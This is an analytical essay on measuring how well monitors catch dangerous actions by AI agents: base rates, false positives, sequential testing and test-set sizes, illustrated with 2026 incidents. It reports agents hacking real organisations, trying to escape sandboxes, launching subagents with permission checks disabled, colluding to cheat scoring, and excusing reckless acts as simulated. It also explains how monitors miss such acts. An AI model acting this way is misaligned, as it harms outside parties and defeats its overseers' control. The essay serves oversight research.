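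The other reason is that errors cluster. According to Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode, repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context. By default it isn't told which code repositories and services belong to the user's company, so it may block every push to one of them until somebody adds it to the settings. Monitors also make more errors on some kinds of work than on others. *StepGuard* (2026) examined 307 false positives from a monitor of the same name, and 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. One of the detectors Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 12% of ordinary harmless trajectories but 39% of harmless ones that the benchmark's makers had designed to look suspicious.

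*TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, provides data to measure the clustering. One guard it tested permanently blocked 147 authorised calls across 1,242 harmless trajectories. If these errors had fallen at random, they would have affected about 139 trajectories, but they affected 101. The clustering is therefore real but moderate, and some of it may come from agents retrying a blocked call.

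The same guard blocked something in 24.7% of harmless trajectories, three times the share with a lasting wrong block. In many of the other blocked trajectories, it only held a call until the agent completed a required step, such as asking the user for confirmation, or correctly stopped a call that the task didn't authorise. A count of sessions with denials, like Gusto's, can't separate these cases.

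Clustering puts the same number of false flags into fewer trajectories. This helps an offline reviewer who can dismiss a whole cluster at once, but it is worse for a user whose agent repeatedly runs into the same mistaken denial.

### Evidence that builds up over a trajectory

A monitor can also wait for several flags before it intervenes. Auto mode, for example, stops the agent and turns to the user after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session. If false denials were independent and occurred on 0.4% of harmless actions, a harmless 200-action trajectory would have about a 1 in 79,000 chance of producing three in a row. Across the hypothetical fleet's 50,000 trajectories, this would happen less than once a day.

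Bayes' rule explains why waiting can help so much. When signals are independent, each one multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio:

$$\text{odds after } k \text{ signals} = \text{prior odds} \times \mathrm{LR}_1 \times \mathrm{LR}_2 \times \dots \times \mathrm{LR}_k$$

A likelihood ratio of 4 is weak evidence. A type of action has this ratio if, for example, it makes up 20% of the steps in dangerous trajectories and 5% in harmless ones. But ten such signals multiply the odds by $4^{10}$, or about a million. The odds that a trajectory in the fleet is dangerous start at 1 to 4,999, and ten signals would raise them to about 210 to 1.

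The monitor also has to count the steps without the signal. The signal occurs in 5% of harmless steps, so it will appear about ten times in a harmless trajectory of 200 actions. Each step without the signal multiplies the odds of danger by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Together, the ten steps with the signal and the 190 without it reduce those odds by a factor of more than 100 million. A monitor that counted only the steps with the signal would flag about half of all long trajectories.

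Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, gave a method for collecting evidence one observation at a time until there is enough to decide. His sequential probability ratio test keeps a running likelihood ratio that compares two hypotheses, here that the trajectory is dangerous and that it is harmless. The monitor classifies the trajectory as dangerous if the ratio rises to an upper threshold and as harmless if it falls to a lower one. Between the thresholds, it takes another observation. The main reason to use the test is that it needs the fewest observations on average to reach a decision when each hypothesis fully specifies how likely the observations are (*Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control*, 2026).

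The thresholds depend on the error rates the designer wants. If $r$ is recall per trajectory and $F$ is the false-positive rate per trajectory, good approximations are

$$\text{upper} = \frac{r}{F}, \qquad \text{lower} = \frac{1-r}{1-F}$$

For the fleet, a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1.8 in 10,000 give an upper threshold of 5,000 and a lower one of about 0.1. A likelihood ratio of 5,000 raises odds of 1 to 4,999 to about even. With the weak signal described above, the test would need about 25 actions on average to clear a harmless trajectory, and 50 to 60 to reach a decision on a dangerous one.

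This calculation assumes that a dangerous trajectory looks different from a harmless one from the first action onward. Real agents can become dangerous partway through, for example after reading a web page containing a prompt injection at action 150. A test that cleared the trajectory at action 25 would miss this. If the monitor keeps running, the earlier harmless steps will have driven its ratio very low by then, and the new evidence has to offset that entire drop. Resetting the ratio at intervals avoids that problem but gives harmless trajectories more chances to cross the upper threshold.

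*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) adapts sequential testing to AI agents. Another model scores the agent after each step, and the method turns these scores into a running ratio with only an upper threshold. It limits the chance of ever flagging a successful trajectory, however long it runs. If the designer knew the exact ratio, a threshold of $1/F$ would keep that chance at or below $F$. In practice the method has to estimate the ratio from past runs, so the guarantee holds only with high probability over the sample of runs used (*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, 2026).

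Sadhuka and colleagues compared their method with a rule that flags a trajectory whenever its score falls below a cutoff. On one question-answering dataset, with a target of at most 40% false alarms, the cutoff rule flagged 60% of successful trajectories, while their method flagged 31%. Their method caught 78% of the failures, compared with 84% for the cutoff rule.

These experiments concerned wrong answers rather than dangerous actions, and their false-alarm target was thousands of times looser than the fleet would need. The formula in *E-valuator* requires more than 16,000 trajectories known to be harmless to set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1.8 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The fleet produces that many trajectories in a working day, but about three of them would be dangerous and could push the threshold too high unless somebody found and removed them.

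### Repeated signals and single acts

The million-fold gain from ten weak signals requires the signals to be independent. Suppose an agent is running a legitimate backup and uploads ten files to a storage location the monitor doesn't recognise. Each upload triggers a flag with a likelihood ratio of 4. A monitor that misjudges the first upload will misjudge the other nine for the same reason, so ten flags provide no more evidence than one. The odds of danger rise from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 1,250. If the monitor multiplied the ratios anyway, it would report a 99.5% chance of danger when the true chance was less than 0.1%. Auto mode's rule of three denials in a row has the same weakness, since a classifier that wrongly blocks a command will probably block the retry.

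Sadhuka and colleagues point out that successive scores for an agent are generally not independent. Their method therefore learns the ratio for the whole sequence of scores instead of multiplying a ratio for each step. This avoids counting the same evidence twice, but it can't add evidence that is missing from the repeated signals.

In PreAct-Bench, where each early step is defensible alone, language models generally got better at detecting a bad trajectory as they saw more of the steps leading up to the unethical act. But they often failed to connect the steps. When Qwen3 models missed a bad trajectory, their reasoning mostly either judged each step in isolation or accepted anything that followed a formal procedure. The trajectories were synthetic and had 5 to 10 steps, so the results may not carry over to sessions of several hundred steps.

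Accumulating evidence across steps helps least when a single act does the harm. In Anthropic's branch-deletion example, the agent would have taken the same first steps if the user had wanted the remote branches deleted, so those steps barely changed the odds. The next command did the damage. An offline monitor could look for further evidence in what the agent did afterwards, but a blocking monitor has to decide on that one command. A flag on that command would need a likelihood ratio of about a million to have an even chance of being correct in the hypothetical fleet, but a monitor with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.4% provides a ratio of only 225.

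## How rare are dangerous actions by AI agents?

Published counts from 2026 range from about 1 run in 12 to about 1 transcript in 69 million. The rate depends on the agents' task, the active safeguards, the model, and how severe an action must be to count, so no single measured number could replace the hypothetical fleet's base rate of 1 in a million.

### From 1 in 12 to 1 in 69 million

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar behaviour. By September it had searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training environments, subagents (agents launched by other agents) and other sources. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged.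 Anthropic found four incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and nothing else as severe. One incident consisted of four runs that attacked the same company, so there were seven dangerous runs, or 1 in 69 million transcripts.

The highest figure is in the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

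The second rate is more than five million times the first, partly because the two organisations counted different things. In all seven of Anthropic's runs, the agent got into somebody's systems, whereas the institute also counted attempts, the most serious of which failed.

Context explains much more of it. The first scan found no sign of internet access in 98% of Anthropic's transcripts, and an agent with no connection can't break into an outside company. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, told them all to attack something, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Anthropic's four incidents happened under much the same conditions. All were hacking exercises with the usual safeguards off, and Claude had internet access by mistake, although the prompts said it had none.

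An earlier count covered only runs of roughly this kind. For *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude had broken into real systems in six of them, which belonged to three incidents. That is 1 run in 23,500, about 3,000 times the rate in the broad search.

It is still about 1,900 times lower than the institute's rate. One likely reason is that the institute's challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models to break the rules, but notes that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed. Anthropic adds that hacking evaluations generally favour persistence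 and creative ways around obstacles.

### Different models, different thresholds

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that the institute catalogued. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 must therefore account for nine of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions, or 21% of the 43 runs in which the institute tested it. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs.

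Anthropic also found large differences between models when it rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations. In a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and the smaller Sonnet 5 in 12%. In simulated coding jobs that an agent could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates are probably higher than in real work, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But if the differences carry over even partly to real work, a company could change its base rate several-fold just by switching models.

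The rate is also higher when less severe actions are counted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that milder violations occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model responses) during the company's internal use. These violations included working around safety classifiers and launching subagents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic gave the same upper limit for similar behaviour by Claude Opus 5. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable because it correctly believed the setting was simulated.

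| What counted | Where | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action, simulated | Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise with no permitted solution | 82% of runs |
| Unsanctioned action against real targets | UK institute's hacking challenge | 1 in 12 runs |
| Bad behaviour excused as simulated | Mythos 5's training | 1 in 4,000 episodes |
| Working around safeguards | Internal use of Mythos 5.1 | under 1 in 10,000 completions |
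| Break-in to a real system | Anthropic's hacking evaluations | 1 in 23,500 runs |
| Break-in to a real system | Anthropic's broad search | 1 in 69 million transcripts |

The rows use different units, so they are only roughly comparable. If a run contains 1,000 completions and violations occur at random, a violation rate of 0.01% per completion would put at least one violation in almost 10% of runs.

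None of these is the base rate for agents in general. An organisation's overall rate is an average over the kinds of work its agents do, weighted by how much of each kind there is:

$$\pi = w_1\pi_1 + w_2\pi_2 + \dots$$

Here $w_1$ is the share of activity of the first kind and $\pi_1$ is the base rate within it. Suppose 1 run in 100,000 took place under conditions like the institute's, with a base rate of 8.2%, and all other runs had the rate from Anthropic's broad search. The overall rate would be about 1 in 1.2 million, and 98% of the dangerous runs would occur under conditions like the institute's.

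### Checking only the risky part

If danger is concentrated like this, a monitor can skip most of the activity, and the base rate in what remains will be much higher. Anthropic's two searches provide real numbers for an example. Suppose someone runs a monitor on the pool of transcripts covered by each search, and the monitor has a recall of 0.9 and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless transcripts.

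| | Broad search | Hacking evaluations only |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 481 million | 141,006 |
| Dangerous runs | 7 | 6 |
| Expected true flags | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Expected false flags | 48,100 | 14 |
| Precision | 0.013% | 28% |

The monitor is equally good in both columns, but in the narrow pool a reviewer could read every flag in a day or two and find most of the dangerous runs. In general, if the part that gets checked holds a share $c$ of the dangerous items and a share $s$ of all items, sorting multiplies the base rate by $c/s$. Here $c$ is 6/7 and $s$ is about 0.03%, so the factor is roughly 3,000.

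In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for transcripts that might involve internet access, but the agent missed a set of them. Staff found that set in August while assembling records for an outside investigation. It contained the seventh run, a fourth incident that dated from January. Better recall from a monitor would not have helped, because nothing was reading those transcripts.

Sorting also requires knowing in advance where the danger is, and in 2026 people got this wrong where it mattered most. Anthropic observed that a hacking exercise with a fictional target can look low-risk because nothing in it is supposed to be real. The company had built up monitoring of its coding agents over the spring, but acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it reviewed only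 a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) lists the sampling rates for one of Anthropic's offline monitors. The monitor read 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and 0.02% of the rest. According to the post, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk were all in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If the monitor picks completions independently at that rate, and an attack is visible in 50 of them, the monitor has only about a 10% chance of reading any of the 50.

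The post also describes an incident involving an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to launch subagents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident because of the deletion. The company believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

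UK AISI had no monitor designed to watch its evaluation either. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

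I don't think this makes sorting a mistake.

Without it, the reviewers in the example would face 48,100 false flags. But they still need to check at least a random sample of the exempt activity, and they can calculate how much reassurance a clean sample offers.

### What zero flags can show

Suppose an organisation checks $n$ independent trajectories and finds nothing dangerous. If the true rate is $\pi$ and the check never misses, the chance of finding nothing is

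$$(1-\pi)^n \approx e^{-n\pi}$$

The chance of seeing no dangerous trajectories in $n$ runs falls to 5% when $n\pi$ is about 3. A rate above $3/n$ would therefore have produced at least one more than 95% of the time, so $3/n$ serves as a 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For each of the five models that did nothing dangerous in 44 runs at the UK institute, the bound is about 7%, which is too high to establish that the model is safe.

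A real monitor misses some cases, so the rate it can see is $\pi r$ and the bound has to be divided by recall:

$$\pi \lesssim \frac{3}{n\,r}$$

Suppose an organisation exempts 100 million transcripts and has a monitor read a random 0.02% of them, or 20,000. If the monitor finds nothing dangerous, the same formula bounds the rate at 1 in 6,700, even with perfect recall, so up to about 15,000 of the exempt transcripts could still be dangerous.

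*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports on a much larger sample. The company's monitor, which refers suspicious sessions to people, covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests of the system. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

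For 20 million trajectories, the bound would be about 1 in 6.7 million with perfect recall, 1 in 6 million with 90% recall, and only 1 in 67,000 with 1% recall. However many trajectories were monitored, they could have contained about $3/r$ dangerous ones, or three if the monitor catches everything and 300 if it catches 1%.

Zero flags also means zero false flags, so the false-positive rate at this severity level is also very low, probably below 1 in 6 million. That would be low enough for the hypothetical fleet. But a monitor that could not raise a top-severity flag would have had the same record, so the monitor's usefulness depends on its recall.

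OpenAI can't yet measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic with confidence. Tarre says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but people had noticed those cases, and a scheming model would presumably try to avoid notice. The bound also doesn't apply to the small share of traffic, under 0.1%, that the monitor did not cover.

A monitor's recall can drop sharply in serious cases. Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

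The search of 481 million transcripts did find that incident again, along with the other three. That is some evidence of good recall, but a scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The incidents Anthropic already knew about may also have been easier to find than the rest.

### Working back from the flag rate

When a monitor raises many flags and nobody has time to check them all, it is tempting to estimate the base rate from the flag rate. Epidemiologists do this with imperfect medical tests, using a formula named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. Let $p$ be the share of all items that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly:

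$$p = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$$

Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

The numerator subtracts the flags that harmless items would have produced anyway, and the denominator corrects for the dangerous items that the monitor missed.

The correction works well when danger is common. If a monitor with a recall of 0.9 flags 10% of runs, and its false-positive rate is somewhere between 0.9% and 1%, the base rate is between 10.1% and 10.2%. Now suppose it flags only 1%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives

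$$\pi = \frac{0.010 - 0.010}{0.900 - 0.010} = 0$$

and with a false-positive rate of 0.9%, it gives

$$\pi = \frac{0.010 - 0.009}{0.900 - 0.009} \approx 0.11\%$$

So a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate decides whether there are no dangerous actions or about 1 in 900. For the hypothetical fleet, with its 10 million actions a day, that is anything from none to 11,000. (If the false-positive rate were 1.1%, the formula would return a negative number, which can only mean that one of the inputs is wrong.)

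To distinguish a base rate of 1 in a million from zero, the organisation would have to know the false-positive rate to within about 1 in a million. This would require a very large test set whose harmless actions match those in deployment almost perfectly, because a slight change in what users ask for could easily move the false-positive rate by more than 1 in a million.

Checking a random sample of the flags does much better. Suppose people examine 500 of the fleet's flags and none is real. By the rule of three, at most about 0.6% of all flags are real. Since the monitor flags 1% of actions and catches 90% of the dangerous ones, the base rate is at most

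$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.006}{0.9} \approx 0.0067\%$$

or 1 in 15,000. That is about 17 times tighter than the range from the Rogan–Gladen correction, and it doesn't require knowing the false-positive rate at all. It does require reviewers who can recognise a real case, and a recall figure that holds up in deployment.

### Copies of the same model

All of these bounds treat trajectories as independent, like separate patients in a medical study. But a company's agents are often copies of one model, working from similar instructions in the same environment, so whatever makes one misbehave may affect many others at once.

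According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board during a hacking evaluation in July 2026, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks, and they worked together to cheat the scoring system.

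An outbreak like this weakens the bound given by the rule of three. Zero events in 20 million trajectories still suggests that no more than about three independent outbreaks would be expected in another 20 million. But if each outbreak involved 700 agents, three outbreaks would produce 2,100 dangerous trajectories, or about 1 in 9,500 instead of 1 in 6.7 million.

UK AISI's count has the same weakness. If its 122 runs were independent, 10 bad runs would imply a true rate of roughly 4% to 15%. But one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. UK AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity, so the range must be wider than that.

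Anthropic's seven runs don't give a better estimate. Four of them attacked the same target, so the seven runs amount to four incidents, and the same outside partner built all four evaluations. If the four incidents were independent, they would be consistent with any rate from 1 incident in 440 million transcripts to 1 in 47 million. If the open internet connection was a single mistake that showed up four times, the search found only one event, and any estimate of how often such mistakes happen is largely guesswork.

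Clustering also means that the base rate may be far from its average on almost every day. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in its evaluation, so the 700 attackers were between 0.7% and 7% of them. At a base rate of 2%, a monitor with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.4% per trajectory would have a precision of about 82%, compared with 0.022% at a base rate of 1 in a million. A flag therefore deserves more attention if reviewers have just confirmed another one from the same batch of agents.

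Misses can cluster as well. If one copy's reasoning leads a monitor to misclassify an attack as a simulation, the same reasoning from other copies will probably do so too. A monitor with 90% recall might catch 90% of the agents in every outbreak, enough to raise the alarm each time, or it might catch every agent in nine outbreaks and miss all of them in the tenth.

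## How well can a monitor's error rates be measured?

Developers can measure a monitor's false-positive rate fairly well, because harmless actions are plentiful. Recall is much harder, because real dangerous actions are scarce and someone has to find them without relying on the monitor. Both rates depend heavily on the choice of test cases. In tests published in 2026, auto mode in Claude Code missed from 6% to 81% of the actions it should have blocked.

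### Scores that depend on the test set's mix

A useless monitor can get excellent scores. For *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a language model judged 660 runs of a customer-service agent, of which 596 had failed. It gave the top failure score to 640 runs, including all 64 that had succeeded. If each of those scores counts as a flag, recall is 97% and the false-positive rate is 100%, so a flag is no evidence of failure. Yet 90% of the flags are correct, simply because 90% of the runs had failed. Accuracy is 87%, and F1, a popular score that combines precision and recall, is 0.93 out of 1:

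$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If only 1% of the runs had failed, the same judge's precision and accuracy would both have been about 1%, and its F1 would have been 0.02.

PreAct-Bench deliberately includes equal numbers of ethical and unethical trajectories. Each task has one ethical trajectory and one that serves a hidden unethical goal, and the monitor sees only the early steps. This pairing stops a monitor from scoring well just by recognising suspicious topics. PreAct-Bench also rewords steps whose phrasing gave the goal away.

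Its main score is F1, and human annotators averaged 0.907. When half the cases should be flagged, a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.667. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, presumably by flagging everything. That beat GPT-4o's average of 0.613.

F1 also ranks the open model Gemma3-27B (0.839) above GPT-5.4 (0.815). The order reverses when precision is recalculated for a base rate of 8%, because Gemma's precision falls to 35% while GPT-5.4's stays at 100%. Gemma missed fewer bad trajectories (14% against 31%), but its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 14% of the good ones, whereas GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged none.

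GPT-5.4's 100% precision holds only for base rates near 8%. The benchmark has at most 1,000 harmless trajectories, so flagging none of them rules out only false-positive rates above about 0.3%. With a false-positive rate of 0.3%, GPT-5.4's precision would still be 95% if 8% of trajectories were bad, but it could be as low as 0.02% if one in a million were bad.

### What AUROC leaves out

Many papers avoid the problem of the mix of dangerous and harmless actions by reporting AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random dangerous action higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it weights every false-positive rate from 0% to 100% equally. A monitor for a large fleet of agents would have to operate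 at a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000, and that range contributes at most 0.00001 to the AUROC.

One invented monitor, Monitor A, ranks 1% of harmless actions above all the dangerous ones and the other 99% below them, so its AUROC is 0.99. Another, Monitor B, ranks 60% of dangerous actions above every harmless action but can't tell the other 40% from harmless ones, so its AUROC is 0.80. On a day's work by the hypothetical fleet, Monitor A would raise about 100,000 false flags before it caught anything, while Monitor B would catch six of the 10 dangerous actions with no false flags.

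Reporting recall at a fixed false-positive rate low enough for practical use, such as 1 in 100,000, is more useful. Readers can then use Bayes' rule to calculate precision for whatever base rate they expect. *Structural Baselines* does this calculation for a detector with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86, depending on calibration. Lowering the detector's false-positive rate from 10% to 5% reduced recall only from 63% to 58%. Precision rose from 25% to 38% if 5% of runs failed, and from 6% to 10% if 1% did. The paper concludes that such a monitor should be used to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review.

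Those precision figures are uncertain because only 21 of the runs behind them had succeeded. A false-positive rate of 10% means that about two of those 21 were wrongly flagged. The true rate could plausibly be anything from 1% to 30%, which would put precision between 10% and 74% when 5% of runs fail.

Developers can also compare monitors at a fixed number of flags. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claimed to have finished a task when they had not. On one benchmark, no language-model judge reached an AUROC above 0.65, partly because the judges took a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. Across two benchmarks, the simple classifiers caught four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge for the same number of flags, a difference that looks smaller in the AUROC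 scores. Developers can count flags on real traffic without labelling anything, and when dangerous actions are rare, the share of actions flagged is almost the same as the false-positive rate.

### How many harmless cases does a test need?

The rule of three also applies to false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 independent harmless actions with no false alarms. With one false alarm, the developer needs about 470,000 actions, and with two, about 630,000. The hypothetical fleet requires a rate of 9 in 10 million, which would take more than 3 million actions to show, even with no false alarms.

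A monitor's true false-alarm rate also has to be well below its target for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the monitor would process 300,000 harmless actions without a false alarm only 5% of the time. If the true rate were 1 in a million, it would pass 74% of the time.

Published tests are usually much smaller. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a layered guard for agents' actions, reports a "0% false positive rate" because the guard blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. A guard that blocks 6% of legitimate actions would have about a 5% chance of getting the same result. Under a stricter setting, the guard blocked 18 of the 50. Most of those errors came from a classifier that was trained on the text of prompt injections and labelled ordinary file writes and emails as attacks with complete confidence.

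Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It wrongly flagged about 40 of them, or 0.4%, so the true false-positive rate for traffic like this is probably between 0.3% and 0.5%. That is precise enough for auto mode. But even zero false positives in 10,000 calls would only have shown that the rate was below 3 in 10,000, and the fleet needs a rate more than 300 times lower than that.

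For a company with many agents, collecting independent observations is harder than collecting many actions. The fleet takes 300,000 actions in about 45 minutes, but those would come from only about 1,500 trajectories, and a monitor's errors tend to cluster within a trajectory. In the worst case, the test would provide 1,500 independent observations, and finding no false alarms would show only that the monitor flags fewer than 1 in 500 harmless trajectories. A sample spread over many users, tasks and days is much more informative than the same number of actions from one afternoon.

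Real traffic may also contain harm that nobody has noticed. A monitor that just met the fleet's requirement would raise 18 flags a day, nine of them correct. A tester who assumed that all the traffic was harmless would count 18 false alarms and get twice the true false-positive rate. People can easily review 18 flags a day and correct this error, if they can recognise the real cases. A developer who skipped this review and retrained the monitor to stop flagging those actions would be training it to ignore the attacks it had caught.

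### How many dangerous cases?

Anthropic also tested auto mode on 52 real overeager actions, and the classifier missed nine of them, or 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Across the fleet, the classifier would miss one action a day at the lower rate and three at the higher rate. Precision depends much less on the miss rate. At the false-positive rate the fleet needs, precision would be 50% with the lower miss rate and 44% with the higher one.

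This interval accounts only for sampling error and is valid only if the 52 cases are typical. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. Those are probably harder for a classifier to recognise too, so the 17% may well be too low.

A developer would need about 220 real cases to estimate a miss rate of 17% to within five percentage points. To show a miss rate below 1%, the monitor would have to catch 300 out of 300. The fleet would produce 220 dangerous actions in 22 days, but people or another detector would have to find them among 220 million actions. The developer can't use the monitor under test to find them, because a test set made up only of its own catches would give it perfect recall.

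Synthetic cases are much easier to get. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send sensitive data out of a company, and auto mode missed 5.7% of them. The sample is large enough to put the true miss rate for attempts of this kind between about 4% and 7%. But that result is little help in estimating how often the classifier would miss an agent that deletes the wrong branches.

### A stress test on ambiguous requests

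In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests they had written. Each request asked the agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. The purpose was clear but the scope often was not. Some requests named an exact target, while others referred only to "the stale jobs" when some of the jobs belonged to the user's colleagues. The researchers decided in advance which targets the agent could touch. A language model then labelled each action against that list, and a human who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

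The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| | Out of scope | In scope |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 27 | 22 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 115 | 89 |

Auto mode missed 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. Its recall of 19.0% was about the same as its false-positive rate, so the likelihood ratio was roughly 1 and a block on this test was no evidence that the agent had overstepped. Auto mode's precision was 55%, but 56% of all the actions were out of scope, so blocking actions at random would have been about as precise.

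The classifier doesn't check edits to project files, which accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. When the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent often changed the underlying records directly. But the classifier did no better on the 160 actions it did check, blocking 30% of those that were out of scope and 32% of those that were permitted.

The results for riskier targets suggest why. When a request concerned production systems or remote branches instead of development ones, auto mode blocked more out-of-scope actions (25% versus 12%) but also many more permitted ones (35% versus 9%). It seems to have reacted to how risky a command looked rather than to whether the user had allowed it.

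Simple rules can fail in the same way. If harmful and harmless maintenance sessions both need administrator rights, a rule that flags every use of those rights will flag both equally often. A developer who dropped the rule could report a large fall in false positives, but recall would fall just as much. Comparing each harmful session with a similar harmless one exposes this problem, whereas a test set that mixes harmful maintenance sessions with harmless essay-writing would hide it.

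### Why the results differ from Anthropic's

Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's 17% and 0.4%, because the workloads are so different. Most tool calls in ordinary employee traffic presumably look nothing like a dangerous action, but in the stress test, the permitted action might be to cancel job 4812 and the forbidden action to cancel the job next to it.

The classifier also lacked information it needed. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's checker missed 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request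 nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old files from a range of tickets but didn't say to delete only the user's own files. A careful human with the same information might have approved many of these actions too.

The researchers then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and resubmitted the same recorded actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. Its likelihood ratio rose from about 0.8 to more than 40, although the classifier had not changed. The error rates depend on how fully a request states its scope, so neither set of figures is the true one. The added statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which real users' instructions seldom are. The higher miss rate is a poor measure of the classifier's judgment, because the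 classifier lacked information it needed. It is still a reasonable measure of how well the classifier protects people who write vague requests, since a missed action does the same harm whatever the reason for the miss.

Clear instructions also changed the agents' behavior. In 384 new runs with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. This is good for safety, but it left no dangerous actions on which to measure the monitor's miss rate.

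Their experiments also show why a test should report both error rates. When they replaced Claude Code's checking model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. The new model had refused to answer every request that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134. A developer who looked only at misses would have chosen the broken monitor. The miss rates were also unstable because the samples were small. The default model judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

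### Attacks written by testers

A developer can also hire outsiders to look for a monitor's weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories to see which ones auto mode would miss. According to Anthropic, the attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public.

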